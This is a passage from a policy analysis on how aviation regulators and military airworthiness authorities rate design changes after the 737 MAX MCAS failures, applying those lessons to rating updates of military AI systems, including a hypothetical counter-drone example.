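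The FAA's training board tested an early version of the new software in 2019 and provisionally decided that pilots did not need a simulator. Boeing then made further changes, and in September 2020 the FAA and its Brazilian, Canadian and European counterparts concluded that every MAX pilot needed a simulator session to practice an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer, and a false angle-of-attack reading on takeoff. The differences training still officially stayed at Level B. The FAA's Technical Advisory Board, made up of experts from the FAA and other government agencies who had not worked on the original certification, noted that Boeing had proposed the session as one-time "special training", taking into account that the aircraft had been out of service for over a year.

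The FAA found the redesign neither substantial nor significant under the Changed Product Rule, and "not novel", yet it kept every approval for itself. It did so because of the crashes, not because of its ratings. A manufacturer making a similar change with the same ratings in an ordinary year would have faced much less scrutiny.

### Where Europe and Canada asked for more

EASA had relied partly on the FAA's work when it accepted the original MAX, and it complained that nobody had adequately identified MCAS as novel or critical. This time it reviewed the hazard assessments of six systems. It found no unsafe conditions, but it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. When EASA's pilots flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, the results differed from the expected results Boeing had recorded. EASA concluded that the problems with Boeing's methods on MCAS "were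 not an isolated case", and Boeing agreed to improve its safety assessments in time for the 737 MAX 10, a longer version.

EASA also banned the MAX from a category of approaches that require especially precise navigation, because Boeing had not suitably tested sensor failures during such approaches. It raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, allowing pilots one second to recognize a problem instead of the half second Boeing had assumed.

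The regulators disagreed most visibly about the stick shaker. A false vane reading can still set it off for the rest of a flight, and EASA and Canada let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. Canada also required colored caps on the breakers to make them easier to find, according to Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return to* (2021). The department added that this did not mean the US version was unsafe.

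The FAA had tried the same idea, pulling a circuit breaker to silence the stick shaker, in simulators and rejected it. Its pilots could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the shaker but caused other problems that were hard to detect. The FAA also rated the false alarm "major". Its own policy would have required a way to silence the alarm if the rating had been "hazardous". As with the original MCAS, the choice between two adjacent ratings determined whether the aircraft needed another protection.

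### The 2020 Act

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Elias (2021) points out in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work. The Act kept the delegation system but added controls, several of which bear directly on what happened to MCAS.

Airliner manufacturers must disclose to the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, controls a safety-critical function or changes the flight path or speed. They must also disclose any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it. MCAS fits both descriptions, and neither depends on how novel or dangerous the manufacturer considers the system. The manufacturer must tell the FAA if a later design change would materially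 alter what it submitted. The FAA must set several points during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system novel. Flight manuals must also describe these automatic systems.

Before the FAA delegates certification of features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the Act requires it to review and validate the assumptions about human behavior. The FAA may skip this step for routine tasks. Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes a stricter rule, summarizing the Act as prohibiting the FAA from delegating the certification of novel features of critical components.

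**Protection of representatives.** The FAA must approve each new representative a company selects, which partly restores the system of individual appointments that ODA replaced. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with representatives' work, and companies may not bar representatives from contacting the FAA directly.

Congress told the FAA to re-examine the **Changed Product Rule** with foreign regulators so that manufacturers would assess a change as part of the whole aircraft. It also told the FAA to define the rule's key terms.

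From late December 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern cockpit alerting system, which Boeing had avoided installing on the MAX. The smaller MAX 7 and the MAX 10 were still uncertified then, so Congress exempted them. In exchange, it required a better safeguard against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. This was a version of what EASA and Canada had wanted, but pilots would not have to pull an awkward circuit breaker.

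### What has been carried out

The disclosure duties have been slow to become regulation. The FAA proposed a rule in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), more than three years after the Act. Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been even slower, and the rule's wording on affected areas is unchanged.

The FAA published a rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. The rule adds the "hazardous" category to the regulations and states that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. It also sets stricter requirements for hidden failures that leave an aircraft one further failure from catastrophe. Much of this was already normal practice, and the rule still allows a single failure to cause a "major" condition if it is rare enough. MCAS was originally rated "major" and relied on a single angle-of-attack vane, so it could have met that standard.

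The Act also ordered an independent review of safety culture and delegation at Boeing and other large manufacturers. A 24-member panel from government, industry, unions and universities reported in February 2024. One member, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash. Over about a year, the panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It did not investigate any particular accident.

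The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit to give ordinary managers less influence over representatives. The panel thought this had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Representatives might therefore have reason to hesitate before calling the FAA, even if they had a legal right to do so.

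In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective.

The MAX 10 received its certificate on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements. It has the improved angle-of-attack system, and its approval triggered the deadlines for the rest of the family. Newly certificated 737s must have the new protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

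### Boeing's delegation in 2026

Boeing's representatives do two kinds of work for the FAA, and most news about the company's "self-certification" covers only one. They help approve designs, which is the stage where MCAS went wrong. They can also issue an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft after checking that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA took back the second task for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), agency staff would inspect every newly built MAX in person. In January 2024, after both withdrawals, a panel covering an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair, and the FAA then limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month.

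Boeing kept its wider delegation, which the FAA renewed in June 2025, according to Particle.news' *FAA Partially Restores Boeing’s Certification Role for 737 MAX and 787*. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. Bloomberg (2026) reported that in February 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, still thought Boeing had more work to do before it could take over completely.

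On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the agency explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had been reaching similar findings. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month. Bedford argued that government inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in manufacturing.

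Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks was a reasonable test of final inspections because both groups checked the same kinds of aircraft, although Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their work. But it could not show whether Boeing would report a design change that made a system more dangerous. A 2017 MAX built to its approved design, with an MCAS that relied on a single sensor, would have passed an inspection that checked whether it matched that design.

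The FAA has kept closer control over design approval for the MAX. When it certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, the areas in which it had known too little about MCAS. But the MAX 7 and MAX 10 went through certification under intense public scrutiny, so their treatment is weak evidence of how the agency will handle an obscure software change on a less notorious aircraft.

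### Which failures of 2016 the new rules would catch

The table assumes that Boeing repeats its 2016 decisions under the Act, and that the FAA enforces the disclosure duties fully.

| What went wrong | Requirement that now applies | Would it catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not learn of the redesign | Disclosure of automatic systems and material changes to them | Probably |
| The crew manual left out MCAS | Manuals must describe such systems | Almost certainly |
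| The FAA delegated approval without examining the assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate them first if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Probably, though only because of one rating |
| A "major" rating allowed a single sensor | No direct ban | Perhaps not |
| The review left out the unchanged vanes | The Changed Product Rule, still under review | Perhaps not |
| Engineers' concerns stayed inside Boeing | Direct contact with the FAA and penalties for interference | Uncertain |

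Disclosure is the most useful of these reforms because the duty to disclose depends on what a system does. Even if Boeing's staff had kept calling MCAS an addition to speed trim and rating its failure "major", they would have had to report that it moved the stabilizer without the pilots' involvement. It would also have been hard to present the increase in its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees as immaterial. Boeing might have tried, since it believed the increase did not affect the hazard rating, but the FAA's own checks during certification would have given the agency another chance to notice the change.

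The limit on delegation is less reliable because it depends on the company's own hazard rating. It would have covered MCAS because Boeing rated an unwanted activation "hazardous" in the operational flight envelope. If Boeing had rated it "major" everywhere, the FAA could have delegated the assessment without examining the assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds. A company that underestimates a danger may therefore avoid the review that would correct its estimate.

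Full disclosure would have helped only if the FAA had read it skeptically. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about the redesign and forecast more crashes, yet it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Had the Act been in force, FAA engineers would have learned about the redesign in 2016, when correcting it would have been cheaper and no airline was yet flying the MAX. But they would have been reviewing Boeing's assumptions about pilots before any crash had cast doubt on them.

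## Who decides how big a change is in military AI

The armed forces certify most of their own aircraft, so they are both the customer for a new capability and the authority that decides whether it is safe. US and British airworthiness rules set out in some detail who rates the size of a change and who has to agree. Usually a government engineer makes the decision, but in both countries developers can decide some questions alone. The rules for AI are newer and leave more questions open.

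### The Air Force's reportable modifications

In the US Air Force, the program office, the government team that manages an aircraft, makes the first judgment, not the contractor. *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024), a bulletin from the Air Force's airworthiness office, covers permanent and temporary changes to hardware, software, technical data and the way crews use an aircraft. Engineers first decide whether a modification is related to airworthiness. A modification is related if it requires verification against almost any criterion in the military's airworthiness handbook, even if someone has already done that verification.

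If the modification is related, the program office assesses the hazards of the whole effort. If the worst hazard's risk is "Serious" or "High" before any mitigation, the modification is "reportable". Certain substitutions of materials in metal parts are also reportable. A delegated engineer may raise a modification to reportable, for example because the program is complex or short of qualified staff, but may not downgrade a reportable one.

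The program office also can't count on tests and analyses it has not yet done. An Air Force engineer could not have lowered the assessed risk of the MCAS redesign by citing a simulator session that no pilot had flown. It is less clear whether the engineer could have counted on pilots to react within a few seconds, since that is an assumption about crews rather than unfinished compliance work.

The program's chief engineer must have the assessment approved before the service awards the contract. The approval comes from the Air Force's technical airworthiness authority or from an engineer to whom that authority has delegated the job. This gives the government a say before a contractor has any money at stake in the answer. But it also means that engineers rate the modification before the contractor has finished designing it, and the bulletin has no separate step for reopening the rating if the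 design later grows. (The consulting firm Dayton Aerospace still lists the bulletin as current, alongside the main airworthiness instruction that the Air Force issued in June 2025.)

The Air Force Test Center (2025), at Edwards Air Force Base in California, requires its engineers to fill in a hazard form early in the design when they modify an aircraft for a flight test, and to update it as the work proceeds. They must report any change that affects the hazards, and whoever asked for the test must tell the Center about changes in the aircraft's configuration or intended use. These rules make the safety analysis less likely to fall behind the design, as it did with MCAS, but an engineer who thinks a change is harmless may still not report it.

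At the Center, a chief engineer recommends whether a modification is reportable, and the director of engineering decides. Reportable modifications then go to the office responsible for that type of aircraft. But if the chief engineer finds that a modification has nothing to do with airworthiness, only the chief engineer has to sign. The director reviews these decisions at least once a year, so the aircraft may have flown many times before the review.

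In a September 2025 memorandum, the Center's commander allowed chief engineers to issue the flight release themselves for modifications that met every criterion in the handbook. Previously, this had required the director. The change meant that the engineer who recommended the rating could also clear the aircraft to fly. The memorandum was due to expire after a year unless the Center wrote the change into its instruction.

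### The Navy's flight clearances

The Navy relies less on ratings. The Naval Air Systems Command issues a flight clearance for a particular configuration of an aircraft within particular limits, and any change to either requires a new or revised clearance (NAVAIR, 2016). Some thresholds are numerical. For example, an aircraft needs a new clearance to carry a bomb or fuel tank that differs from its certified weight by more than 5 percent.

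There is no such number for software, but NAVAIR's list of changes that need a clearance includes any revision to flight-control software or to systems that supply it with data. The March 2016 redesign of MCAS would have needed one, however severe or novel Boeing considered it. NAVAIR defines the clearance process as an independent engineering analysis, so somebody outside the development team would have reviewed the redesign, though they might not have asked about its reliance on a single vane.

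Developers have more say over software that does not affect flight, propulsion or weapons control. Changes to it generally need no clearance. NAVAIR's manual lets the person leading the subsystem's development, or the team leader for a weapon's software, decide whether software belongs in this group. That person certifies in writing that there is no airworthiness concern, and the engineer responsible for the aircraft must have the certificate. Developers are therefore classifying their own software. Requiring a written certificate discourages carelessness, but it would not stop a developer who was sincerely mistaken, as Boeing's engineers seem to have been about MCAS.

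NAVAIR can also approve software versions that do not exist yet, through a "green box" clearance that lets a team install new versions without seeking approval each time. It grants these clearances case by case, generally for flight tests of software that is not connected to the aircraft's primary systems or whose design keeps it from affecting airworthiness. This would be convenient for developers who retrain an AI model every few weeks. But NAVAIR would be judging the separation between the software and the rest of the aircraft once, instead of judging each version, so safety would depend on that separation working.

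The Navy's three software levels also show how narrow an airworthiness rating is. Level I includes software that directly controls flight and software that times the release of weapons. Level III, "non-critical", includes the fire-control radar, which helps the crew aim. That ranking makes sense for judging whether the aircraft will stay in the air. But an update to software that picks out targets could rank low and still change who gets killed, so another process has to catch such updates.

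Some details in NAVAIR's 2016 manual may be out of date, because NAVAIR's *AIRWorks Non POR UAS Brief* cites a later version of the instruction the manual is based on.

### Aircraft that the FAA has already certified

Many military aircraft, including the KC-46 tanker, began as civil designs, and the services rely heavily on the civil regulator, the FAA, for these aircraft. The Air Force Test Center follows FAA requirements when it modifies an FAA-certified aircraft that the Air Force owns, and uses its own process only if the work cannot be done under FAA oversight. The FAA (2015) has a separate order on approving design changes to military versions of civil aircraft.

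The Navy can base a flight clearance on an FAA certificate. An engineer in the program first checks whether the Navy will fly the same configuration, within the same limits and for the same kind of use. If so, NAVAIR informs its technical specialists but does not ask them for an engineering assessment. If the Navy has its own requirements, the specialists review those.

This avoids a lot of duplicated work, and repeating most civil tests would gain the military little. But the military inherits any mistake in the civil classification. If the Navy had bought a standard 737 MAX in 2017 and flown it as an airline would, its specialists would have had no reason under this rule to examine MCAS. They would have reviewed the differences on a version converted for military work, but not necessarily the flight-control software it shared with the airliner.

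### What British design companies may decide

Britain lets some companies make the decision themselves. The Military Aviation Authority's *Changes in Type Design*, a rule from the regulator of British military flying, divides changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics, weapons or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. (A "major change" in this sense is a category of change. It is separate from the "major" rating for the severity of a failure.)

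The Type Airworthiness Authority, the official responsible for the aircraft's design, normally decides which category applies. An ordinary design company can only recommend a category and justify it, but one with the relevant "privilege" can classify the change itself.

To get this privilege, a company has to satisfy the regulator that it is competent, and the official has to invoke the privilege in writing. The company may then classify changes and approve the minor ones, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Military Design Approved Organization*. It can therefore classify its own change as minor and approve it without anyone outside the company agreeing to either step beforehand. If the official who invoked the privilege leaves the post, the privilege lapses after three months unless the successor renews it.

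Most of the checks come afterwards or from inside the company. The company must record the reasons for every classification, the official can sample those records, and the regulator can overrule a classification. A company verification engineer who did not produce the evidence must check it. An outside evaluator appointed by the official would normally examine it as well, but for minor changes under privilege the official may agree to rely on the company's engineer. The regulator has also stopped requiring a form for each minor change, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/NAA/21/36*, so it has one less way to notice a change in the wrong category.

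The privilege resembles the authority of Boeing's Authorized Representatives but covers only minor changes. For a major change, the official must apply to the regulator, which decides whether to examine the certification itself or leave that to the official. The regulator expects to examine only some major changes, depending on how complex they are and how well the people involved have performed before.

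### How the MCAS redesign would have rated

The Military Aviation Authority's certification manual, the *MMAC*, gives more detailed tests for a major change. The 2016 redesign of MCAS would probably have met at least one of them, an appreciable effect on operational characteristics, because it extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The manual's examples of major changes also include adjustments to flight-control software that make the aircraft handle worse. Boeing would have replied that the redesign was meant to improve handling, which was true as long as the angle-of-attack vane worked.

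Other tests in the manual depend on how dangerous a failure would be. Certification standards sort software into levels, with A the most demanding. A change to Level A or B software is major unless it only alters a value within a range that engineers have already verified. Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would not qualify for that exception if engineers had verified only the original limit. Level C usually applies to software whose failure is rated "major", and a change at that level is major only if it alters the software significantly, as when engineers rework it for a new processor. An assessor who accepted Boeing's "major" failure rating and looked only at the Level C test could have called the redesign a minor change.

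Canada's military is stricter on this point. Under the Government of Canada's *Design Change Categorization Checklist* (2019), a change is major if it is likely to introduce a new hazard rated "major" or worse. By that standard, even Boeing's own hazard rating made the original MCAS a major change. The checklist also warns assessors that a change to one system can affect the airworthiness of others.

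Both the British manual and the FAA guidance under which Boeing started the MAX tell assessors to add up successive increases in weight. The British manual usefully mentions successive software changes too, but it does not explain how to add them up. Three weight increases can be totalled as a percentage, but there is no obvious way to total three revisions of a control law.

The table compares how much each set of rules leaves to the developer.

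| Rules | Who rates the change | Who can check the rating | What the developer may decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, modifications | Government program office | Technical airworthiness authority or a delegated engineer | Nothing, under the 2024 bulletin |
| US Navy, flight clearances | Many changes need a clearance automatically | NAVAIR's airworthiness staff | That a subsystem raises no airworthiness concern |
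| UK, company without the privilege | Type Airworthiness Authority, on the company's recommendation | The regulator | Nothing |
| UK, company with the privilege | The company | Type Airworthiness Authority, by sampling, and the regulator | The category, and approval if the change is minor |

Even where the last column reads "nothing", government engineers depend on the developer's account of what the software does. The FAA also had the authority to look more closely at MCAS.

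### AI in British military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority has issued two notices on AI in aircraft. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) acknowledged that standards for certifying such systems were lacking, promised more guidance, and told developers to follow the regulator's existing principles until then. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers a wider range of equipment, including air traffic management, and gives more practical advice, but it is still guidance rather than a binding rule.

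For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a certification review item and agree with the regulator on how to show that the AI is safe. This item is much like the FAA issue paper that MCAS never had. The regulator gets involved because the system uses AI and affects safety, whether or not the developer considers it novel or dangerous. For drones too small or low-risk to need full certification, the regulator recommends an early conversation.

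The regulator also advises developers to keep a trained model fixed once it is part of an aircraft. It warns that a system still adapting in flight would be very difficult to certify for safety-related work. Each new version of a fixed model is a change that somebody can rate, whereas a model that kept learning in service could become more dangerous without anyone proposing a change.

The notice does not specify whether retraining a fixed model is a minor or a major change. Under the certification manual, a change that uses novel technology is major because there is little experience of using it safely, so the first AI model in a flight-control system would almost certainly count as major. A retrained version is harder to classify, because the regulator would already have accepted the technology and the methods of checking it, and the new version might look like an extension of something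 familiar, as MCAS did.

The exception for values within a verified range fits AI badly. In conventional software, a value such as the 2.5-degree limit has a known meaning, and engineers can test both ends of its range. A neural network has thousands or billions of internal values, which training adjusts together. Each could stay within its old range while the network's behavior changed greatly. An assessor who applied the exception literally could classify a new model as a change of parameters and let it through.

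The regulator considers it infeasible to test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, and recommends designs that depend less on the AI, such as those with a conventional safety monitor that keeps the system's behavior within bounds. Such a monitor would also make updates easier to classify, because it would limit what a new version of the model could do. Engineers would still have to make sure that one faulty sensor could not affect both the monitor and the model.

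### How the Pentagon tests AI updates

Outside airworthiness, the question is more often whether a change calls for new tests than whether it is major. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which testers check whether a system works in realistic use. The manual draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing of autonomous systems, has a section on that directive.

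Testing has to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and continue after the system enters service. This requirement is a better starting point than the FAA had with MCAS, because it assumes that the system will change. But a team can meet it by running every test on every version or by running a few tests on the versions it considers important, so someone still has to judge which versions are important.

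Under the manual, the heads of the armed services and defense agencies carry out the procedures through their program managers and test organizations. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the program offices, must approve any exception to or departure from the procedures for systems on an oversight list. This provides an outside check when program managers ask to skip a test, but the check may be weaker when they think an update is too small to need a test and so see no reason to request an exception.

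Some of the manual's technical requirements would catch changes that look trivial on paper. Training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so testers have to allow for differences that do not appear in any list of design changes. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different equipment, which can alter the model's answers even though a program manager might see it as a minor technical step.

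The manual's most useful protection against a developer's own judgment is a set of test data that the developer never sees. Testers keep this independent set in addition to one they share with developers so that both measure the model in the same way. The independent set has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. Erroneous inputs matter because MCAS would have passed almost any test that gave it only correct readings.

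How testers report the results also matters. Suppose a model identifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and a retrained version identifies 960. The new version might have corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. Its score has risen by one percentage point, which suggests a small change, but its results differ on at least 70 images. If the 30 new mistakes all involve ambulances, the update is important regardless of its average score.

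The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because its testing methods are the most mature. The Department of Defense has also published guidance on earlier stages of testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### Commercial language models

DoD Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes the language models that companies sell to defense departments. The Pentagon intends to add both when its test procedures have matured. Until then, the manual does not specify who decides whether a new version of a commercial language model needs a fresh evaluation, though another policy or the supplier's contract may.

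The decision is awkward for a military customer because the supplier knows far more about what it changed in a model and why. The supplier may have made the update mainly to please its civilian users. If it describes the new version as a modest improvement, the customer is in roughly the position of an FAA engineer reading that MCAS was an addition to speed trim. The supplier may believe its description, and for most users it may be accurate. But the supplier may know too little about how a particular military unit uses the model to rate the change reliably for that unit.

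The independent test set would be especially valuable here. Testers could run it on each new version before anyone had decided how important the update was, without needing the supplier to tell them what had changed.

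## What military AI developers can and cannot learn from MCAS

An independent test set can show how a new model behaves, but someone still has to decide how much more testing each update needs. The MCAS case is useful for that decision, although most writers who apply it to AI have focused on other lessons.

### Lessons other writers have drawn

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the crashes that a safety-relevant decision must never rest on "one unvalidated feed". In an AI system, that feed might be a camera, a database or another model's output. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) likewise recommends using several sensors, and also calls for "real-time corrective learning". The second recommendation is doubtful. MCAS failed because it adjusted to false readings from the vane, and a version that learned in flight from the same vane might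 have learned the wrong thing.

John McDermid argues in *Accidental autonomy* (University of York, 2019) that MCAS made decisions about stalls without involving the pilots, so Boeing had in effect built an autonomous system without recognizing it as one. People who have to take over from such a system need knowledge and time. McDermid adds that designers who expect an operator to step in have to make sure the operator can do so.

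*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines why people rely too heavily on automated systems. It says MCAS may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, which was to design for what pilots already know from training and experience. It recommends that developers who depart from an established design philosophy justify the departure and explain it to existing users.

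*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on organizations. "Normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, describes how people come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper argues that Boeing expanded MCAS's authority while judging each change acceptable, and that AI companies run a similar risk when they define, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations.

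This account only partly fits MCAS. The largest increase came in a single step in March 2016, before any airline had flown the MAX, so there had been no series of uneventful airline flights to make the dangerous version look safe. The account better describes the belief that pilots would react within a few seconds, which decades of flying older aircraft had seemed to confirm.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which deals directly with military AI, argues that AI companies have taken over decisions about acceptable risk and replaced traditional safety methods with ill-defined alternatives. If so, these companies have more freedom than Boeing, which chose the rating for an MCAS failure but used a scale that regulators and industry bodies had defined.

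### Rules for rating a change

None of these works explains how to rate an individual update. The seven rules below are inferences from the MCAS record, though some overlap with the published advice.

Developers should rate a change by the worst effect it could have, however small the edit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example from finance. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, which switched on a dormant function on the eighth server. In about 45 minutes Knight's system made more than four million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

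This rule would be useless if applied literally to weapons, because almost any fault in a weapon could kill someone, so every update would get the highest rating. The rater should therefore ask what harm the change makes newly possible or much more likely.

Developers should compare each new version with the last one that someone fully assessed, which may be several releases old. For MCAS, that was apparently Revision C of the software requirements. Someone comparing the certified Revision E only with Revision D would probably have noticed little more than a higher activation threshold, because the low-speed values were already in D. Comparing with the last fully assessed version also reveals small changes that add up over several releases.

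Developers should reassess a system's rating whenever it gains authority, operates in new conditions or depends on different inputs. The 2016 redesign made all three changes by raising MCAS's limit, extending its use to low speeds and removing the G-force condition. In a letter introducing the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Christopher Hart asked whether poor communication had hidden the risks of designing software for one scenario and then modifying it for another. The same problem could become common in military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the use of modern AI in a wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems.

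A rating can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. According to Kelsey Atherton in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army expected heavy missile attacks in Iraq in 2003, which would have justified letting its Patriot air-defense system act largely on its own. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. On 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile, killing both people on board. The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the jet's identification signal did not get through. The Army later required crews to use manual mode against aircraft, but still usually allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles.

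Developers should also list what they expect operators to notice and do, and how quickly, and test those assumptions. In another 2003 shootdown, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy missile, and the operator approved its recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". It was wrong to assume that an operator who was formally in control would check the machine. The tests should use ordinary crews and include the alarms and distractions of a real failure, which Boeing's simulator sessions lacked. Some tests should take place outside a simulator. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, warns that weapons developers who rely only on simulation could miss hidden failures.

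These tests go out of date too. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) explains that people learn to judge difficult cases by doing many simple ones, which are the first tasks to be automated. As a result, an operator who would have caught a mistake in a system's first year might miss it in the third.

The person who rates a change should not be the one who suffers if the rating delays it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report outside the management chain under pressure to release, and that managers answer safety objections in writing. Another option is an independent firm. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) imagines one, spun off from a manufacturer and overseen by the FAA, that would have analyzed how MCAS could fail and checked that typical pilots could learn to handle it.

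But the same paper describes how credit rating agencies, paid by the companies issuing the securities, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that they cut to junk almost overnight in the 2008 crisis. An outside firm may be just as reluctant to give a military AI system a high risk rating if the developer can hire someone else next time. The government should therefore choose and pay the assessor.

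An auditor should re-rate a sample of the changes that developers called minor, since these get the least attention from anyone else. Suppose developers rate 100 changes minor and five of those ratings are wrong. An auditor who checks 10 at random has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and would have to check 45 for a 95 percent chance. Concentrating on changes to the system's authority, operating conditions or inputs, and adding a few others at random, would be more efficient.

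Audits also need staff. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, one FAA inspector oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing personnel doing work for the agency but reviewed the work of only nine in fiscal year 2014. The Pentagon's independent operational test office could audit ratings of AI updates, but according to War on the Rocks, a secretary of defense ordered a restructuring that cut the office's resources by 80 percent.

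Finally, developers should tell operators about a change before the operators encounter it, and let them practice if it changes what they must do. Kahn and colleagues describe a software update that Tesla sent to two million cars in December 2023 to keep drivers more attentive. Drivers received a written summary, which they could ignore, and no training. That would not be enough for an operator who suddenly had half as much time to stop a weapon. The Ethiopian crew's experience showed that even good information has limits.

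### A counter-drone update, rated two ways

The following example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are illustrative.

An air base uses an automatic gun against small drones. An AI model classifies each approaching object from radar and camera data. If the model identifies a hostile drone 1,000 meters away, the system starts a countdown and fires when it ends unless the operator cancels. The gun has to fire before the drone comes within 400 meters, so the countdown can last only as long as the drone takes to fly 600 meters. The system ignores anything faster than a set speed.

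The enemy then starts using faster drones. The developer raises the speed limit from 50 to 120 meters per second, about 270 miles per hour. The fastest drones would now cover the 600 meters in 5 seconds, so the developer shortens the countdown from 12 seconds to 5 for every target.

The update looks harmless when it is rated as a small edit. The developer has changed two numbers in a settings file. The model, the gun and the system's purpose are the same, and a human can still cancel. The developer compares the update with the current release and calls it minor. The update could still be dangerous even if all the evidence for it is accurate: the usual software tests, a trial in which the gun hits a fast target drone, and a line in the release notes.

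A rater who followed the seven rules would ask what else flies at those speeds. Friendly helicopters pass the base at about 70 meters per second. Under the old limit, the system would have ignored them even if the model misclassified them as drones. The speed limit was therefore a safeguard, like the G-force condition in the original MCAS. Without that safeguard, one wrong classification could start a countdown against a helicopter. The worst new effect would be the death of a friendly crew, so the update belongs in the highest category.

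The rater would also look at releases before the current one. The last full assessment covered a version with a limit of 30 meters per second and a 20-second countdown. The table assumes that the model misclassifies one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as a drone.

| | Last full assessment | Current release | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (meters per second) | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| Time to cancel | 20 seconds | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
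| Friendly aircraft passing below the limit in 100 days | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| False countdowns in 100 days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share that operators fail to cancel | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Shots at friendly aircraft in 100 days | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

The update makes a mistaken shot 100 times as likely as under the current release, cutting the expected interval between such shots from 25,000 days to 250. A mistaken shot is also 400 times as likely as under the last version anyone assessed.

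Before testing, the developer could only guess the model's error rate on faster aircraft and the operators' failure rate. The small-edit route never requires the developer to measure either. Under the rules, the rater would ask for the model's results on friendly aircraft at the new speeds, including cases with a blocked camera. The rater would also ask for trials in which ordinary operators, busy with their usual radio traffic, faced false countdowns without warning.

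The number of trials needed depends on how low a miss rate the developer wants to show. To be 95 percent confident that operators miss fewer than 20 percent of false countdowns, testers would need 14 trials in a row without a miss. To show that they miss fewer than 2 percent, as assumed in the table for the 12-second countdown, testers would need 149. Operators would then have to practice with the shorter countdown before the base used it.

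### Where the comparison breaks down

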